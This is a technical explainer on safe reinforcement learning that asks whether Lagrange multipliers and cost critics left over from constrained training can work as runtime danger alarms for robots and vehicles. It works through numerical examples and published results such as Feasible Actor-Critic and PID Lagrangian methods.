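# Using Lagrange multipliers and cost critics from safety-constrained training as runtime danger monitors

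## Constrained training and the numbers it leaves behind

Reinforcement learning builds a controller by trial and error. A program called the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures how well the task is going. Over many attempts, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose an action in each state, so that it collects more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds limits on harm. For example, a warehouse robot should deliver quickly but also rarely hit anything.

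Training under such limits produces a Lagrange multiplier and a cost critic as well as a policy. The multiplier is a weight that converts units of harm into units of reward, and the critic is a learned function that predicts future harm. The finished policy can run without either of them. But both concern safety, already exist when training ends, and take little extra computation to read, which makes them appealing as a runtime warning system. Whether they suit that job depends on what they measure, which depends on how training produces them.

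### Reward, cost and budget

Most work in the field starts from the constrained Markov decision process, a sequential decision problem in which the agent maximises reward while keeping expected total cost within a budget $d$ set by the designers. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) traces the framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state $s$ and action $a$. The cost $c(s,a)$ is a training signal that marks harm, separate from the reward $r(s,a)$.

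Robotic hands make a concrete case. In the setting of Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RBGA*, the state is the configuration of the hand and the object it holds, an action is a command to the hand, and the reward measures progress on the manipulation. The cost penalises unsafe behaviour that could damage the hand or its surroundings, and the budget covers one whole attempt. In symbols, the problem is

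$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, shrinks rewards and costs that arrive later.

Designers can subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, but then they have to guess how heavily to weight harm against reward. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of −100, where an agent may still choose the collision if it expects to gain more than 100 in reward elsewhere. With a budget, designers set the amount of harm they will tolerate, and training finds the weight.

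However, the budget limits the expected cost of an episode, not the cost at every state, as *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* (2026) points out for its own version of the problem. A policy can meet a budget of 0.1 by causing ten units of cost in one episode out of a hundred and none in the rest. Stricter constraints, such as a torque limit that must hold at every instant, are harder to train for. Designers can also choose a cost whose average is easy to interpret. Kushwaha and colleagues note that if $c$ equals 1 on entering a failure state and 0 otherwise, $J_C$ is essentially the discounted probability of failure.

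### The Lagrangian and its updates

The usual way to train under a budget folds the constraint into the objective. The result is the Lagrangian,

$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big),\qquad \lambda\ge 0,$$

where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, maximising this expression is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalised reward, $r-\lambda c$. If λ is too small the policy overspends its budget, and if λ is too large the policy gives up reward for safety that nobody asked for. The right value minimises the dual function $g(\lambda)=\max_\pi\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)$.

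Minimising $g$ is attractive because $g$ is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) also showed that the minimum equals the best reward attainable in the original constrained problem. But $g$ is hard to evaluate, because each evaluation requires finding the best policy for one λ, and for a neural network that search is not convex.

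Practical algorithms therefore never finish it. They improve the policy for a while under the current λ, measure the cost that the policy incurs, and then move the multiplier by a small step $\eta$ in proportion to the overspend:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d)\big).$$

This method is usually called dual ascent. The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the budget and falls otherwise, as *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) describes. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), an early version for deep networks, updates the multiplier more slowly than the policy.

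Training updates the single multiplier using a policy's average cost over many episodes, so the multiplier has the same value in every state. In other designs, multipliers can vary between states. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) trains a state-wise multiplier, a nonnegative function over states, and some controllers obtain solver multipliers by solving a new constrained problem at each control step.

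### When a multiplier is positive, and what its size means

At the optimum the multiplier and the unspent budget obey a rule, complementary slackness:

$$\lambda^*\,\big(J_C(\pi^*)-d\big)=0.$$

One of the two factors has to be zero. If the best policy leaves some budget unspent, the multiplier is zero. If the multiplier is positive, the best policy spends the budget exactly, and the constraint "binds". The proof that Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, give for minimisation problems carries over in one line. With no duality gap,

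$$J_R(\pi^*)=\max_\pi\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda^*)\ \ge\ J_R(\pi^*)-\lambda^*\big(J_C(\pi^*)-d\big)\ \ge\ J_R(\pi^*).$$

The chain begins and ends with the same number, so the term in the middle must vanish.

The converse does not hold, since a constraint can bind and still have a multiplier of zero. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives a simple example: minimise $x^2$ subject to $x\ge 0$. The solution is on the boundary, but the multiplier is zero because loosening the constraint would not change the solution.

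Economists call the multiplier the shadow price. It equals the gain in the objective per unit of relaxation when the constraint is relaxed slightly. In Lee's example, the objective is in dollars and the constraint is in kilowatts, so the multiplier is in dollars per kilowatt. Lee cautions that the shadow price holds only for small changes, and that it describes what a newly optimised solution would achieve under the new limit, not how the old solution would perform.

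### A worked example

Suppose a delivery robot can make each trip fast or slowly. A fast trip earns 10 and damages one parcel on average, so its cost is 1. A slow trip earns 4 and has a cost of 0.2. The budget is 0.4 damaged parcels per trip.

Always driving fast breaks the budget, and always driving slowly leaves half of it unspent. The best policy mixes the two at random. If $p$ is the share of fast trips, the expected cost is $p+0.2(1-p)$, which reaches 0.4 at $p=0.25$. The reward is then $0.25\times10+0.75\times4=5.5$. (Random mixing is normal in these problems; a policy that always makes the same choice often cannot land on the budget.)

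Replacing a slow trip with a fast one adds 6 units of reward and 0.8 units of cost, so the multiplier is $\lambda=6/0.8=7.5$ units of reward per damaged parcel. Raising the budget by 0.01, to 0.41, confirms this by increasing the reward by 0.075, to 5.575. With this multiplier, a fast trip is worth $10-7.5=2.5$ and a slow one $4-0.2\times7.5=2.5$, so the robot has no reason to prefer either speed.

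Dual ascent finds this value of λ only roughly. If training starts at λ = 5 with a step size of 1, fast trips look better, so the policy drives fast every time, exceeds the limit by 0.6 and pushes λ to 5.6. This repeats until λ reaches 8.0, where slow trips look better. The policy then stays under the limit by 0.2 a round, and λ falls to 7.8, 7.6 and 7.4, at which point fast trips look better again and λ jumps back to 8.0. The cycle continues indefinitely, with one fast round to every three slow ones. On average that is the correct 25% mix, but each round is all fast or all slow, and an engineer who stops training at an arbitrary moment saves whichever λ is current. *Constrained Flow Policy Updates* attributes the same behaviour in real training to the way the multiplier accumulates past violations. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor,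 Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares the plain update with one remedy, which adds terms for the current violation and for how fast the cost is growing.

For monitoring, the revealing exercise is to change the example's numbers one group at a time.

| Situation | Share of fast trips | Damaged parcels per trip | Reward | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 0.4 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| A fast trip earns 16 instead of 10 | 25% | 0.4 | 7 | 15 |
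| Both speeds damage twice as many parcels, and the budget doubles | 25% | 0.8 | 5.5 | 3.75 |
| Original trips, with the budget raised to 1.2 | 100% | 1 | 10 | 0 |

The multiplier λ measures how much more reward the robot could earn per unit of extra damage budget, so it can fall while the likelihood of harm rises. When fast trips earn more reward, λ doubles although the robot damages the same number of parcels as before. When both speeds damage twice as many parcels and the designers double the budget to match, λ halves. With a generous budget, λ is zero even though the robot damages a parcel on every trip, the highest rate in the table.

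Something similar happens in trained systems. Spoor and colleagues trained 25 policies on each of eight simulated robot tasks from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, using different fixed multipliers from 0.1 to 10, and plotted return (total reward) against cost. The slope of such a curve shows how much return an extra unit of cost brings at that point, and it differed between tasks and between budgets within one task. They also trained policies with the ordinary multiplier update at budgets of 10 and 25. On a task where the robot drives to goals, the larger budget raised the return from 6.62 to 22.83, roughly one unit of return for each extra unit of cost. On a task where it drives in circles, the return barely changed (42.43 and 41.80, with wide variation between runs). An observer who saw only the slopes would have judged the two robots to be in very different positions, yet at the budget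 of 10 they incurred nearly the same cost, 9.06 and 9.61.

### The cost critic

A cost critic is a learned function that predicts the discounted future cost from a state, or from a state and an action, under a given policy. The version with an action is

$$Q_C^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{j\ge t}\gamma^{\,j-t}c(s_j,a_j)\ \Big|\ s_t=s,\ a_t=a\Big],$$

and $V_C^\pi(s)$ is its average over the actions the policy would take in $s$. The definition satisfies a Bellman equation, which splits the future into the next step and everything after it:

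$$Q_C^\pi(s,a)=c(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q_C^\pi(s',a')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ the action that the policy takes there. Training exploits this split. After each observed step the algorithm nudges the network's output for $(s,a)$ towards the cost just incurred plus $\gamma$ times the network's own output for $(s',a')$. News of a collision thus travels backwards, over many updates, to the states that tend to precede it.

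The multiplier's update needs only an average cost, which the algorithm can get by counting. The policy's update needs the cost critic, because an episode may contain hundreds of actions and one collision, and the algorithm has to work out which actions to discourage. It uses the cost advantage, $A_C(s,a)=Q_C(s,a)-V_C(s)$, which is positive when an action is expected to lead to more cost than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. A second critic does the same for reward, and the policy shifts towards actions with a high value of $A_R-\lambda A_C$. Here λ sets how heavily the cost critic's forecast for the current state counts against the task reward.

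The critic is closer than the multiplier to what a warning system needs because it varies from state to state and is measured in units of harm, but its value is still not a probability. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode. A certain collision three steps away gives a critic value of $0.9^3\approx0.73$. An even chance of that collision gives 0.36, and a certain collision ten steps away gives 0.35. The last two values are almost the same, although the situations call for different responses. The critic's value also depends on the policy it was trained on, so a critic trained on a cautious driver's behaviour predicts the harm expected under cautious driving, even if someone else is now driving.

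Some algorithms already consult a critic while the system is acting. In Yu and colleagues' method for robotic hands, the program tracks how much of the budget $d$ is left in the current attempt, $b_t=d-\sum_{j<t}\gamma^jc_j$. At each step during the early part of training, an older policy learned from recorded data and a newer policy still in training each propose an action, and a specially trained cost critic estimates the future cost of both. The hand takes the older policy's action only if its estimated cost fits within the remaining budget and does not exceed the newer policy's estimate by more than a set margin. If neither action fits the budget, the hand takes the one with the lower estimated cost. For actions that do fit, Yu and colleagues prove that the cost so far plus the expected future cost stays below $d+\varepsilon_C$, where $\varepsilon_C$ bounds the critic's error. The size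 of such errors in practice has to be judged from the evidence on how well critics predict harm.

### The vocabulary of monitoring

A monitor is a rule that reads a signal during operation and raises an alarm when the signal crosses a threshold. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) describes the monitor's job more broadly, as checking for violations of a safety property and triggering a corrective action. For example, the warehouse robot might run a monitor that halts it whenever its cost critic's output exceeds 0.3. The following terms are important for judging such a monitor.

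- An *alarm* is the crossing itself. The critic reads 0.34 and the robot halts.
- A *miss* is harm that no alarm preceded. The critic stays at 0.1 and the robot clips a shelf.
- A *false alarm* is an alarm where no harm would have followed. The robot halts for a sheet of plastic that it would have passed without touching.
- *Lead time* is the interval between alarm and harm. Two seconds of it are little use to a robot that needs three seconds to stop.
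- *Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Among a hundred moments with a stated risk of 30%, harm should follow about thirty.
- *Distribution shift* is a difference between the conditions of training and those of deployment. In an example from Ferreira and colleagues, a pedestrian detector trained in summer meets people in winter clothes.

False alarms are hard to count because when a robot halts, testers can't see what would have happened had it driven on. They have to let it continue or replay the moment in simulation. A simple threshold alarm doesn't need calibrated scores. It can work well if the score ranks dangerous moments above safe ones, even if the values mean nothing as probabilities. But an operator who wants to weigh the downside of stopping against the chance of a collision needs accurate probabilities, which neural networks often fail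 to provide. Ferreira and colleagues warn that these networks can give wrong outputs with high confidence.

### Three questions a monitor might answer

When people say a monitor detects "dangerous situations", they may mean at least three different things: that satisfying the constraint would require giving up a lot of reward, that harm is likely, or that the situation is unfamiliar.

Research on monitoring image classifiers shows why harm and unfamiliarity should be treated as separate questions. Much of this research builds out-of-distribution detectors, which flag inputs unlike the training data. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that monitors should aim to catch the classifier's errors, and that unfamiliarity is only a proxy for them. In one example, they progressively brighten a standard set of small photographs. The classifier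 was right on 93.7% of the original images and still right on 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, so a monitor that rejected all of those brightened images would mostly reject correct answers. The classifier also got about 6% of the original images wrong, and a perfect detector of unfamiliarity would let those errors through.

How much safety reduces task performance is a separate question from whether harm is likely and whether the situation is familiar. In a narrow aisle beside a loading bay, the robot may have to crawl to stay safe, which delays its deliveries. Harm is unlikely while it crawls, and it has driven the aisle a thousand times. At a blind corner where it often hit trolleys during training, harm is likely even though the place is familiar. A repainted floor is unfamiliar but may be harmless.

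Multipliers are designed to measure how much reward the safety constraint takes away, cost critics to estimate expected harm, and out-of-distribution detectors to measure unfamiliarity. An engineer can still use one in place of another, but whether this works depends on the particular system. A multiplier works as a harm alarm only if harm tends to occur where staying safe sacrifices the most reward. That is plausible when the same obstacle both slows the robot and threatens it. It fails when the multiplier rises because deliveries have become more valuable, and further training on the safety constraint won't fix this.

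## The single multiplier, frozen or updated at deployment

A single multiplier has one value for the whole task, and that value stops changing when training ends. A monitor that compares it with a threshold will therefore raise its alarm in every state or in none. The delivery robot's λ is 7.5 both when the robot is waiting at an empty loading bay and when it is taking a corner too fast.

Designers accept this because in training the multiplier only has to bring the average cost down to the budget. *EigenSafe* (2025), a method for assessing the safety of learned controllers, has a multiplier that in theory should vary with state and action, but its implementation uses one positive number, which grew large enough during training to enforce the constraints. Other methods discard the multiplier after training. *State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications*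 (2026), a study of controllers for mobile networks, describes an earlier method, AC-CORD, that does this.

### What the final value depends on

A frozen λ can't rank whole tasks by danger either, as the goal and circle tasks of Spoor and colleagues showed. The best fixed λ varies widely between tasks. For each of the eight tasks, they found the fixed λ at which the average cost met a budget of 25, then repeated this for a second budget. In the first four tasks below, a robot moves around hazards, and in the other four, a simulated walking or running robot has a speed limit.

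| Task | Best λ, budget 25 | Second budget | Best λ, second budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.80 | 10 | 1.07 |
| Goal | 2.31 | 10 | 4.67 |
| Button | 4.33 | 10 | 7.95 |
| Push | 0.73 | 10 | 2.24 |
| Hopper | 1.11 | 400 | 0.07 |
| Walker2d | 1.19 | 400 | 0.53 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.70 | 400 | 0.79 |
| Ant | 1.28 | 400 | 0.61 |

Tightening the budget from 25 to 10 raised the best λ by a third on Circle and tripled it on Push. This reversed which task had the higher λ, so the ranking of tasks by λ also depends on the budget. On Hopper, λ fell almost to zero when the budget rose to 400, although the robot was then allowed to incur sixteen times as much cost.

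At a budget of 25, the best values of λ differ sixfold between tasks, even though the study's later experiments rescale the policy's updates to cancel differences in reward magnitude. An early version of the study had listed those differences as a limitation, since λ converts cost into reward and the tasks' rewards are on different scales. The learning algorithm also seems to matter. In a preliminary test on Circle with five runs per setting, Spoor and colleagues switched algorithms and got a different curve of return against cost for the same robot and hazards.

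Most engineers will have a λ that training adjusted automatically, which adds some noise of its own. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the usual update is what control engineers call integral control. That explains the cycling in the delivery-robot example. Their remedy adds a proportional and a derivative term:

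$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_P\,\xi_k+K_I\,I_k+K_D\,\partial_k\big).$$

Here $\xi_k$ is the current overspend, $I_k$ is the accumulated overspend, $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, and the three $K$s are gains the engineer chooses.

The early version of Spoor and colleagues' study compared the two updates on four tasks, with one choice of gains and the derivative term switched off. The new update gave a smoother λ. After the policy first got down to the cost limit, the share of training steps over the limit fell from 44.7% to 17.3% on Circle and from 20.8% to 2.2% on Push. On Button it rose slightly, from 24.4% to 26.6%, and on Goal the policy never got down to the limit. The documentation for OmniSafe, the software library the study used, has similar cautions about the plain update. Its *Lagrangian Methods* warns that results are sensitive to the starting value and step size of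 λ, and its *Case Study* reports large swings in constraint violations during training.

Even without swings, λ may settle slightly off the optimum. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) notes that with a fixed step size, the multiplier stays within a bounded distance of the optimal value but is not guaranteed to reach it, although the gap was small in its experiments.

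The policy also depends on the path λ took during training, not just its final value. On Button and Push, runs with an automatically updated λ earned higher returns than runs with the best fixed λ. Spoor and colleagues attribute this to the order of learning, because the updated runs optimised reward first and then corrected back towards the limit. To interpret a policy labelled "λ = 4", someone would need to know the budget, the reward, the algorithm and the training history, and they would still have no signal that changes from one moment to the next.

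### Keeping the update running

The obvious fix is to keep updating λ after deployment. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) proposes this because in some problems no frozen λ gives the right policy, a reason unrelated to monitoring.

In their example, an agent moves between three places. It earns reward for time spent at $R_0$, but must spend at least a third of its time at each of $R_1$ and $R_2$. From $R_0$ it must move to $R_1$ or $R_2$, and from either of those it can stay or return to $R_0$. Each requirement has its own multiplier, which acts as a bonus for time in that place. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent does best by spending half its time at $R_0$, which leaves less than the required two thirds for $R_1$ and $R_2$. If the larger multiplier exceeds 1, the agent goes to the corresponding place and stays there.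 If both equal 1, all three places give the same reward and every policy is optimal, including those that break the requirements.

They solve this by making λ an input to the policy. During training, the algorithm draws states and multipliers at random and learns what to do for each combination. In operation, λ starts at zero and the policy runs for a block of steps. The program then raises λ if the agent fell short of its requirement in that block, lowers λ if the agent exceeded the requirement, and starts the next block with the new value. In the three-place example, the agent swings between always leaving $R_1$ and always staying there, and only the average over many blocks is a third.

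Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that long-run averages meet every constraint with probability one, and that average reward falls short of the optimum by at most $\eta B^2/2$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ bounds how far any single step can deviate from the requirement. The proof assumes that some policy satisfies all the constraints with some margin and that each block gives an unbiased estimate of the policy's long-run average. In their simulation, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four respective regions, and all 100 runs of 200,000 steps met these targets. These results do not limit what happens in any particular block or step.

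They describe the running multiplier as a memory. As long as it never hits zero, it equals the step size $\eta$ times the accumulated shortfall. In safety terms, the shortfall is the total cost so far minus the total budget so far.

Other systems apply the same update at different intervals. The method in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts each deployment at λ = 0 and updates λ after each episode based on the cost the agent incurred. If an episode exceeds the budget, the agent acts more cautiously in the next one, but λ stays fixed during each episode.

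### How late the alarm comes

Suppose a collision costs 1, the budget is 0.1 per step, and a monitor raises an alarm when λ exceeds 1. The multiplier follows

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+0.5\,(c-0.1)\big).$$

Each collision adds 0.45 to λ, so three in a row raise it to 0.45, 0.90 and 1.35, and the alarm sounds at the third. Each safe step subtracts only 0.05, so the alarm stays on for the next six safe steps, and λ returns to zero after 27.

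Collisions that are spread out are even harder to catch. A robot that hits something every tenth step never triggers the alarm, because nine safe steps exactly cancel each collision's effect on λ. This robot is on budget, so it satisfies the constraint. One collision every nine steps is over budget, but λ gains only 0.05 per nine-step cycle and first exceeds 1 at the thirteenth collision.

A larger step size doesn't change what the signal measures. If the policy ignores λ, multiplying the step size by ten multiplies every value of λ by ten, which has the same effect as dividing the threshold by ten. The engineer could set the alarm to sound at the first collision, but it would then sound for every isolated collision too. Adding proportional and derivative terms helps more. With all three gains at 0.5, a first collision raises λ straight to 1.4, and one safe step brings it down to 0.35. But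 λ still stays at zero until something incurs a cost above the per-step budget, so no version of this signal can sound the alarm before the first harm occurs.

A λ that is still updated at deployment can detect a sustained rise in the rate of harm. Factories have used the same arithmetic since the 1950s, in CUSUM charts, to notice when a production line starts turning out more defects. A fleet operator could use λ to learn that robots at one site have been exceeding their cost limit for a week, provided that the robots can measure their own costs. This is harder at deployment than in training, where a simulator reports every collision, because some harm is discovered late. A damaged parcel, for example, may not be noticed until a customer opens it.

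If the policy takes λ as an input, λ is harder to interpret as a danger signal. A high λ then makes the agent more cautious, so the monitor would give its strongest warning as the robot slows down, when the risk in the next few steps may be lower than it was at λ = 0.

How early λ can warn of danger depends largely on what counts as a cost. If designers assign a cost to near misses as well as collisions, λ can rise before a collision occurs. The early warning then comes from the cost function they wrote, which a monitor could evaluate directly.

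### Turning the budget into a limit on each action

Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, takes roughly that route. His Constraint Projection Safety Shield uses no multiplier. It checks each action that the policy proposes against a limit and replaces the action if its cost would be too high. With budget $B$, cost so far $C_t$ and $T-t$ steps remaining, the limit is

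$$\tau_t=\frac{B-C_t}{T-t}\;g_t,$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The factor $g_t$ is at most 1 and shrinks when traffic is dense or changing quickly. The cost is a hand-written measure of proximity to other vehicles or to the edge of the road. Because the check happens before the car acts, a rejected action could serve as a warning ahead of harm, which a running λ cannot give.

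The budget part of the limit tightens only when the shield has already failed, although Tomashevskiy describes the limit as tightening while the car uses up its budget. Suppose $R$ units of budget remain for $n$ steps, so that the limit before the traffic factor is $R/n$. An action that respects this limit leaves at least $R(n-1)/n$ for the remaining $n-1$ steps, which is at least $R/n$ per step. So the budget part stays the same or loosens unless the car takes an action that exceeds it. The theory rules that out by assuming that an acceptable fallback action always exists. A falling budget limit would therefore be a useful sign that the car had run out of acceptable actions, though only after the fact. Any earlier tightening has to come from the traffic factor.

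Across four simulated driving tasks, each under four levels of changing traffic, adding the shield cut the learned policy's average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The experiment didn't include a shield with a fixed distance threshold, so it can't show whether the budget accounting helped beyond keeping distance from other cars. The benefit was much smaller in the merging task under the most changeable traffic, where the rate fell from 0.0254 to 0.0198. Tomashevskiy notes that the experiments used few random seeds.

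*ProSh* (2025) also maintains a risk budget during execution, but it checks actions against a learned estimate of future cost. When no action fits the budget, it uses the same fallback as the robotic-hand method. The estimate lets it account for harm several steps away, but its protection depends on how accurate the estimate is.

### Comparing multipliers across several constraints

A system with several constraints has a multiplier for each, and comparing their sizes gives some information that a single multiplier can't. In Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' four-region simulation, the requirements that were harder to meet had higher multipliers on average over time. The ranking at any one moment can be different. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Assignment over Stochastic Graphs via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) updates its multipliers during deployment, and which one is largest keeps changing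 as priority shifts to the constraints the agents neglected in earlier cycles. A multiplier's long-run average is therefore a better guide to a constraint's difficulty than its current value, which reflects recent neglect. Comparing either averages or current values requires constraints in the same units, such as shares of time.

Some designs force the multipliers onto a common scale. Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *World Models as Adversaries*, train a driving planner against simulated traffic that learns to provoke its mistakes. The planner has separate limits on violations such as collisions and leaving the road. A softmax function turns one adjustable score $\zeta_m$ per limit, plus a fixed score for progress, into positive weights that sum to 1. If $h_m$ is the rate of violation $m$ minus the allowed rate, training moves each score in proportion to

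$$\lambda_m\Big(h_m-\sum_{\ell}\lambda_\ell h_\ell\Big).$$

A constraint gains weight when its excess is above the weighted average, so over time the weight concentrates on the worst violation.

The weights don't show how large that violation is. The collision weight climbs towards 1 whether collisions and road departures exceed their limits by 2 and 1 percentage points or by 20 and 10, though it climbs faster in the second case. The weights also depend on each other. If progress, collisions and road departures have equal scores, each has a weight of 0.33. Raising the collision score by 2 lifts its weight to 0.79 and lowers the other two to 0.11, even if the car leaves the road as often as before.

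Nie and colleagues caution that these bounded weights do not certify an optimal solution as ordinary multipliers can. Complementary slackness, for example, no longer applies, because a softmax weight is always positive and so a positive value doesn't show that a constraint binds. The weights are also averages over training scenes, and an engineer can use them to identify which rule was hardest for the planner to keep in those scenes. The violation rates, which training already computes to update the weights, are a better measure of how badly the planner broke that rule.

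## Multipliers learned separately for each state

A multiplier learned separately for each state can respond to a situation before any harm occurs. A neural network takes the state as input and outputs a multiplier λ(s), which a monitor could read at every step and compare with a threshold. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) introduced such a network as part of a training method. It also proposed using the network to show whether any policy could still keep the system safe, starting from a given state.

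Their example is emergency braking. A car that can decelerate at no more than 5 m/s² approaches a stationary obstacle. At 10 m/s it needs 10 metres to stop. With 12 metres left, it can avoid the obstacle if it brakes soon enough. With 8 metres left, it will crash whatever it does, so the state is infeasible.

### How λ(s) should behave

Methods with a single multiplier limit the cost averaged over all starting states. Feasible Actor-Critic instead requires $V_C^\pi(s)\le d$ at every starting state from which some policy can achieve it. Its Lagrangian weights each state's excess cost by that state's own multiplier:

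$$\mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb E_s\Big[V_R^\pi(s)-\lambda(s)\big(V_C^\pi(s)-d\big)\Big],$$

where $V_R^\pi(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from $s$. If a table held one multiplier per state, each visit to $s$ would change its entry by

$$\lambda(s)\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda(s)+\eta\,(V_C^\pi(s)-d)\big).$$

The update for $\lambda(s)$ is the usual dual ascent step, except that it uses the cost critic's forecast for one state instead of the average cost. Over a long training run, $\lambda(s)$ depends on what policies can achieve from $s$.

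| State | Effect of the updates | λ(s) after long training |
|---|---|---|
| The best policy stays under the limit with room to spare | They lower λ(s) until it reaches zero | Zero |
| The best policy has to give up reward to meet the limit | They raise λ(s) until the policy gives up enough reward | Finite |
| No policy can meet the limit | They always raise λ(s) | Grows without limit |

The zero and finite cases follow from complementary slackness, applied to one state at a time. The infinite case follows because the forecast cost exceeds $d$ under every policy, so each update raises the multiplier. Ma and colleagues assume no duality gap, but acknowledge that this assumption may fail in complex tasks.

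An alarm that sounds only in infeasible states comes too late to avoid the crash, although the car could still tighten the seat belts. To prevent harm, a monitor would have to react to finite multiplier values, which should appear while a safe option still exists. But finite values also appear in states that the policy handles safely at some loss of reward, so alarms there could often be false.

A multiplier can't reach infinity during training, so Ma and colleagues needed a finite threshold. At the optimum, the gradient of the reward balances λ times the gradient of the cost, so the size of the reward gradient divided by that of the cost gradient suggests how large a finite multiplier is likely to be. They used the ratio of the average sizes, which they describe as a heuristic, and got a threshold of 2 in their experiments.

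### The evidence in Feasible Actor-Critic

The evidence for λ(s) as an indicator consists of two illustrated episodes, each shown in three frames. In one, a small simulated robot has to reach buttons while avoiding fixed and moving obstacles. At first λ(s) is above 2, and the robot turns and waits for a moving block to pass. Once the block has gone, λ(s) drops to a finite value while the robot steers around fixed obstacles, then reaches zero when the path is clear. In the other episode, λ(s) is finite while a simulated car swings around a cluster of obstacles, then zero as the car drives straight to its goal.

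These values look sensible, but the authors selected the episodes, and the paper does not independently check which states were infeasible. The start of the robot's episode is particularly hard to interpret. Seeing the robot escape once does not show whether waiting for the block would have kept the cost within the limit on average. If it would have, then a safe policy existed and the state was feasible after all.

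The paper's results for the policy are much stronger. Ma and colleagues ran 100 test episodes on each of the two tasks and called an episode dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe. Their policy had 3 dangerous episodes on the robot task and 8 on the car task, while three methods that limit only the average cost had between 47 and 77. Their policy also earned the lowest return on both tasks.

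Those results show that training with state-wise multipliers made the policy safer. They don't show whether λ(s) works as an alarm, because the paper doesn't report how often λ(s) exceeded 2 in the 11 dangerous episodes and in the 189 others. The 10% limit corresponds to a cost critic limit of $0.1/(1-0.99)=10$, so λ(s) can be zero in a state from which the robot will take an unsafe action about one time in twelve.

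### Infeasible, or only badly handled?

Ma and colleagues argue that λ(s) can distinguish infeasible states, where no policy could meet the limit, from states where the current policy is poor. The cost critic cannot make this distinction because it predicts costs only for the current policy. In one frame from each episode, the critic's value was above the limit. For the robot waiting for the block, λ(s) was also above 2, so they classed the state as infeasible. For the car among the obstacles, λ(s) was finite, so they concluded that a better policy could have met the limit. They add that the critic is a poor guide to whether a constraint binds, because its value would have to equal the limit exactly and learned values are never that accurate.

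The argument is right about the critic, and a large λ(s) does add some information, because it means the forecast cost stayed above the limit through many updates while the penalty kept growing.

However, λ(s) depends on the critic for all its information about cost, so it also accumulates the critic's errors. If the critic overestimates the cost of every available action in a safe state, λ(s) grows there just as it would in an infeasible one. It also grows if a safe manoeuvre exists but the policy never learns it. The value of λ(s) also depends on how often training visits the state. The table below uses a step size of 0.001 and an alarm threshold of 2.

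| State | Excess cost at each visit | Visits | λ(s) | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infeasible and common | 1 | 20,000 | 20 | Yes |
| Infeasible and rare | 1 | 200 | 0.2 | No |
| Infeasible, rare and five times as costly | 5 | 200 | 1 | No |
| Feasible, but safety requires giving up a lot of reward | 0 once λ(s) settles | Many | 5 | Yes |

An infeasible state with an excess cost of 1 needs 2,000 visits before λ(s) reaches the threshold. The monitor therefore misses dangerous states that are rarely visited, including the one with the highest cost. It also raises an alarm in a state that the policy can handle safely. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would catch all the infeasible states in the table, but the feasible state would still trigger the alarm, as would other feasible states with small positive multipliers.

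In a neural network, states share parameters, so the arithmetic is less exact. But the network still learns from states the agent encountered, and a successful agent learns to avoid infeasible ones. *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021) also trains a multiplier network, alongside a safety index, a function that is high in dangerous states and that a safe policy can always bring down. In a simple collision-avoidance task, Ma, Liu and colleagues used exhaustive sampling to find the infeasible states and found that the agent encountered very few of them. Avoiding these states is good for the policy, but it leaves the multiplier network with few examples of the states it is supposed to detect.

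A related method, from *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021), avoids infeasible states by assuming that a safe action exists in every possible starting state. Its training objective ignores the constraint in all other states, so the network's values of λ(s) there are extrapolated.

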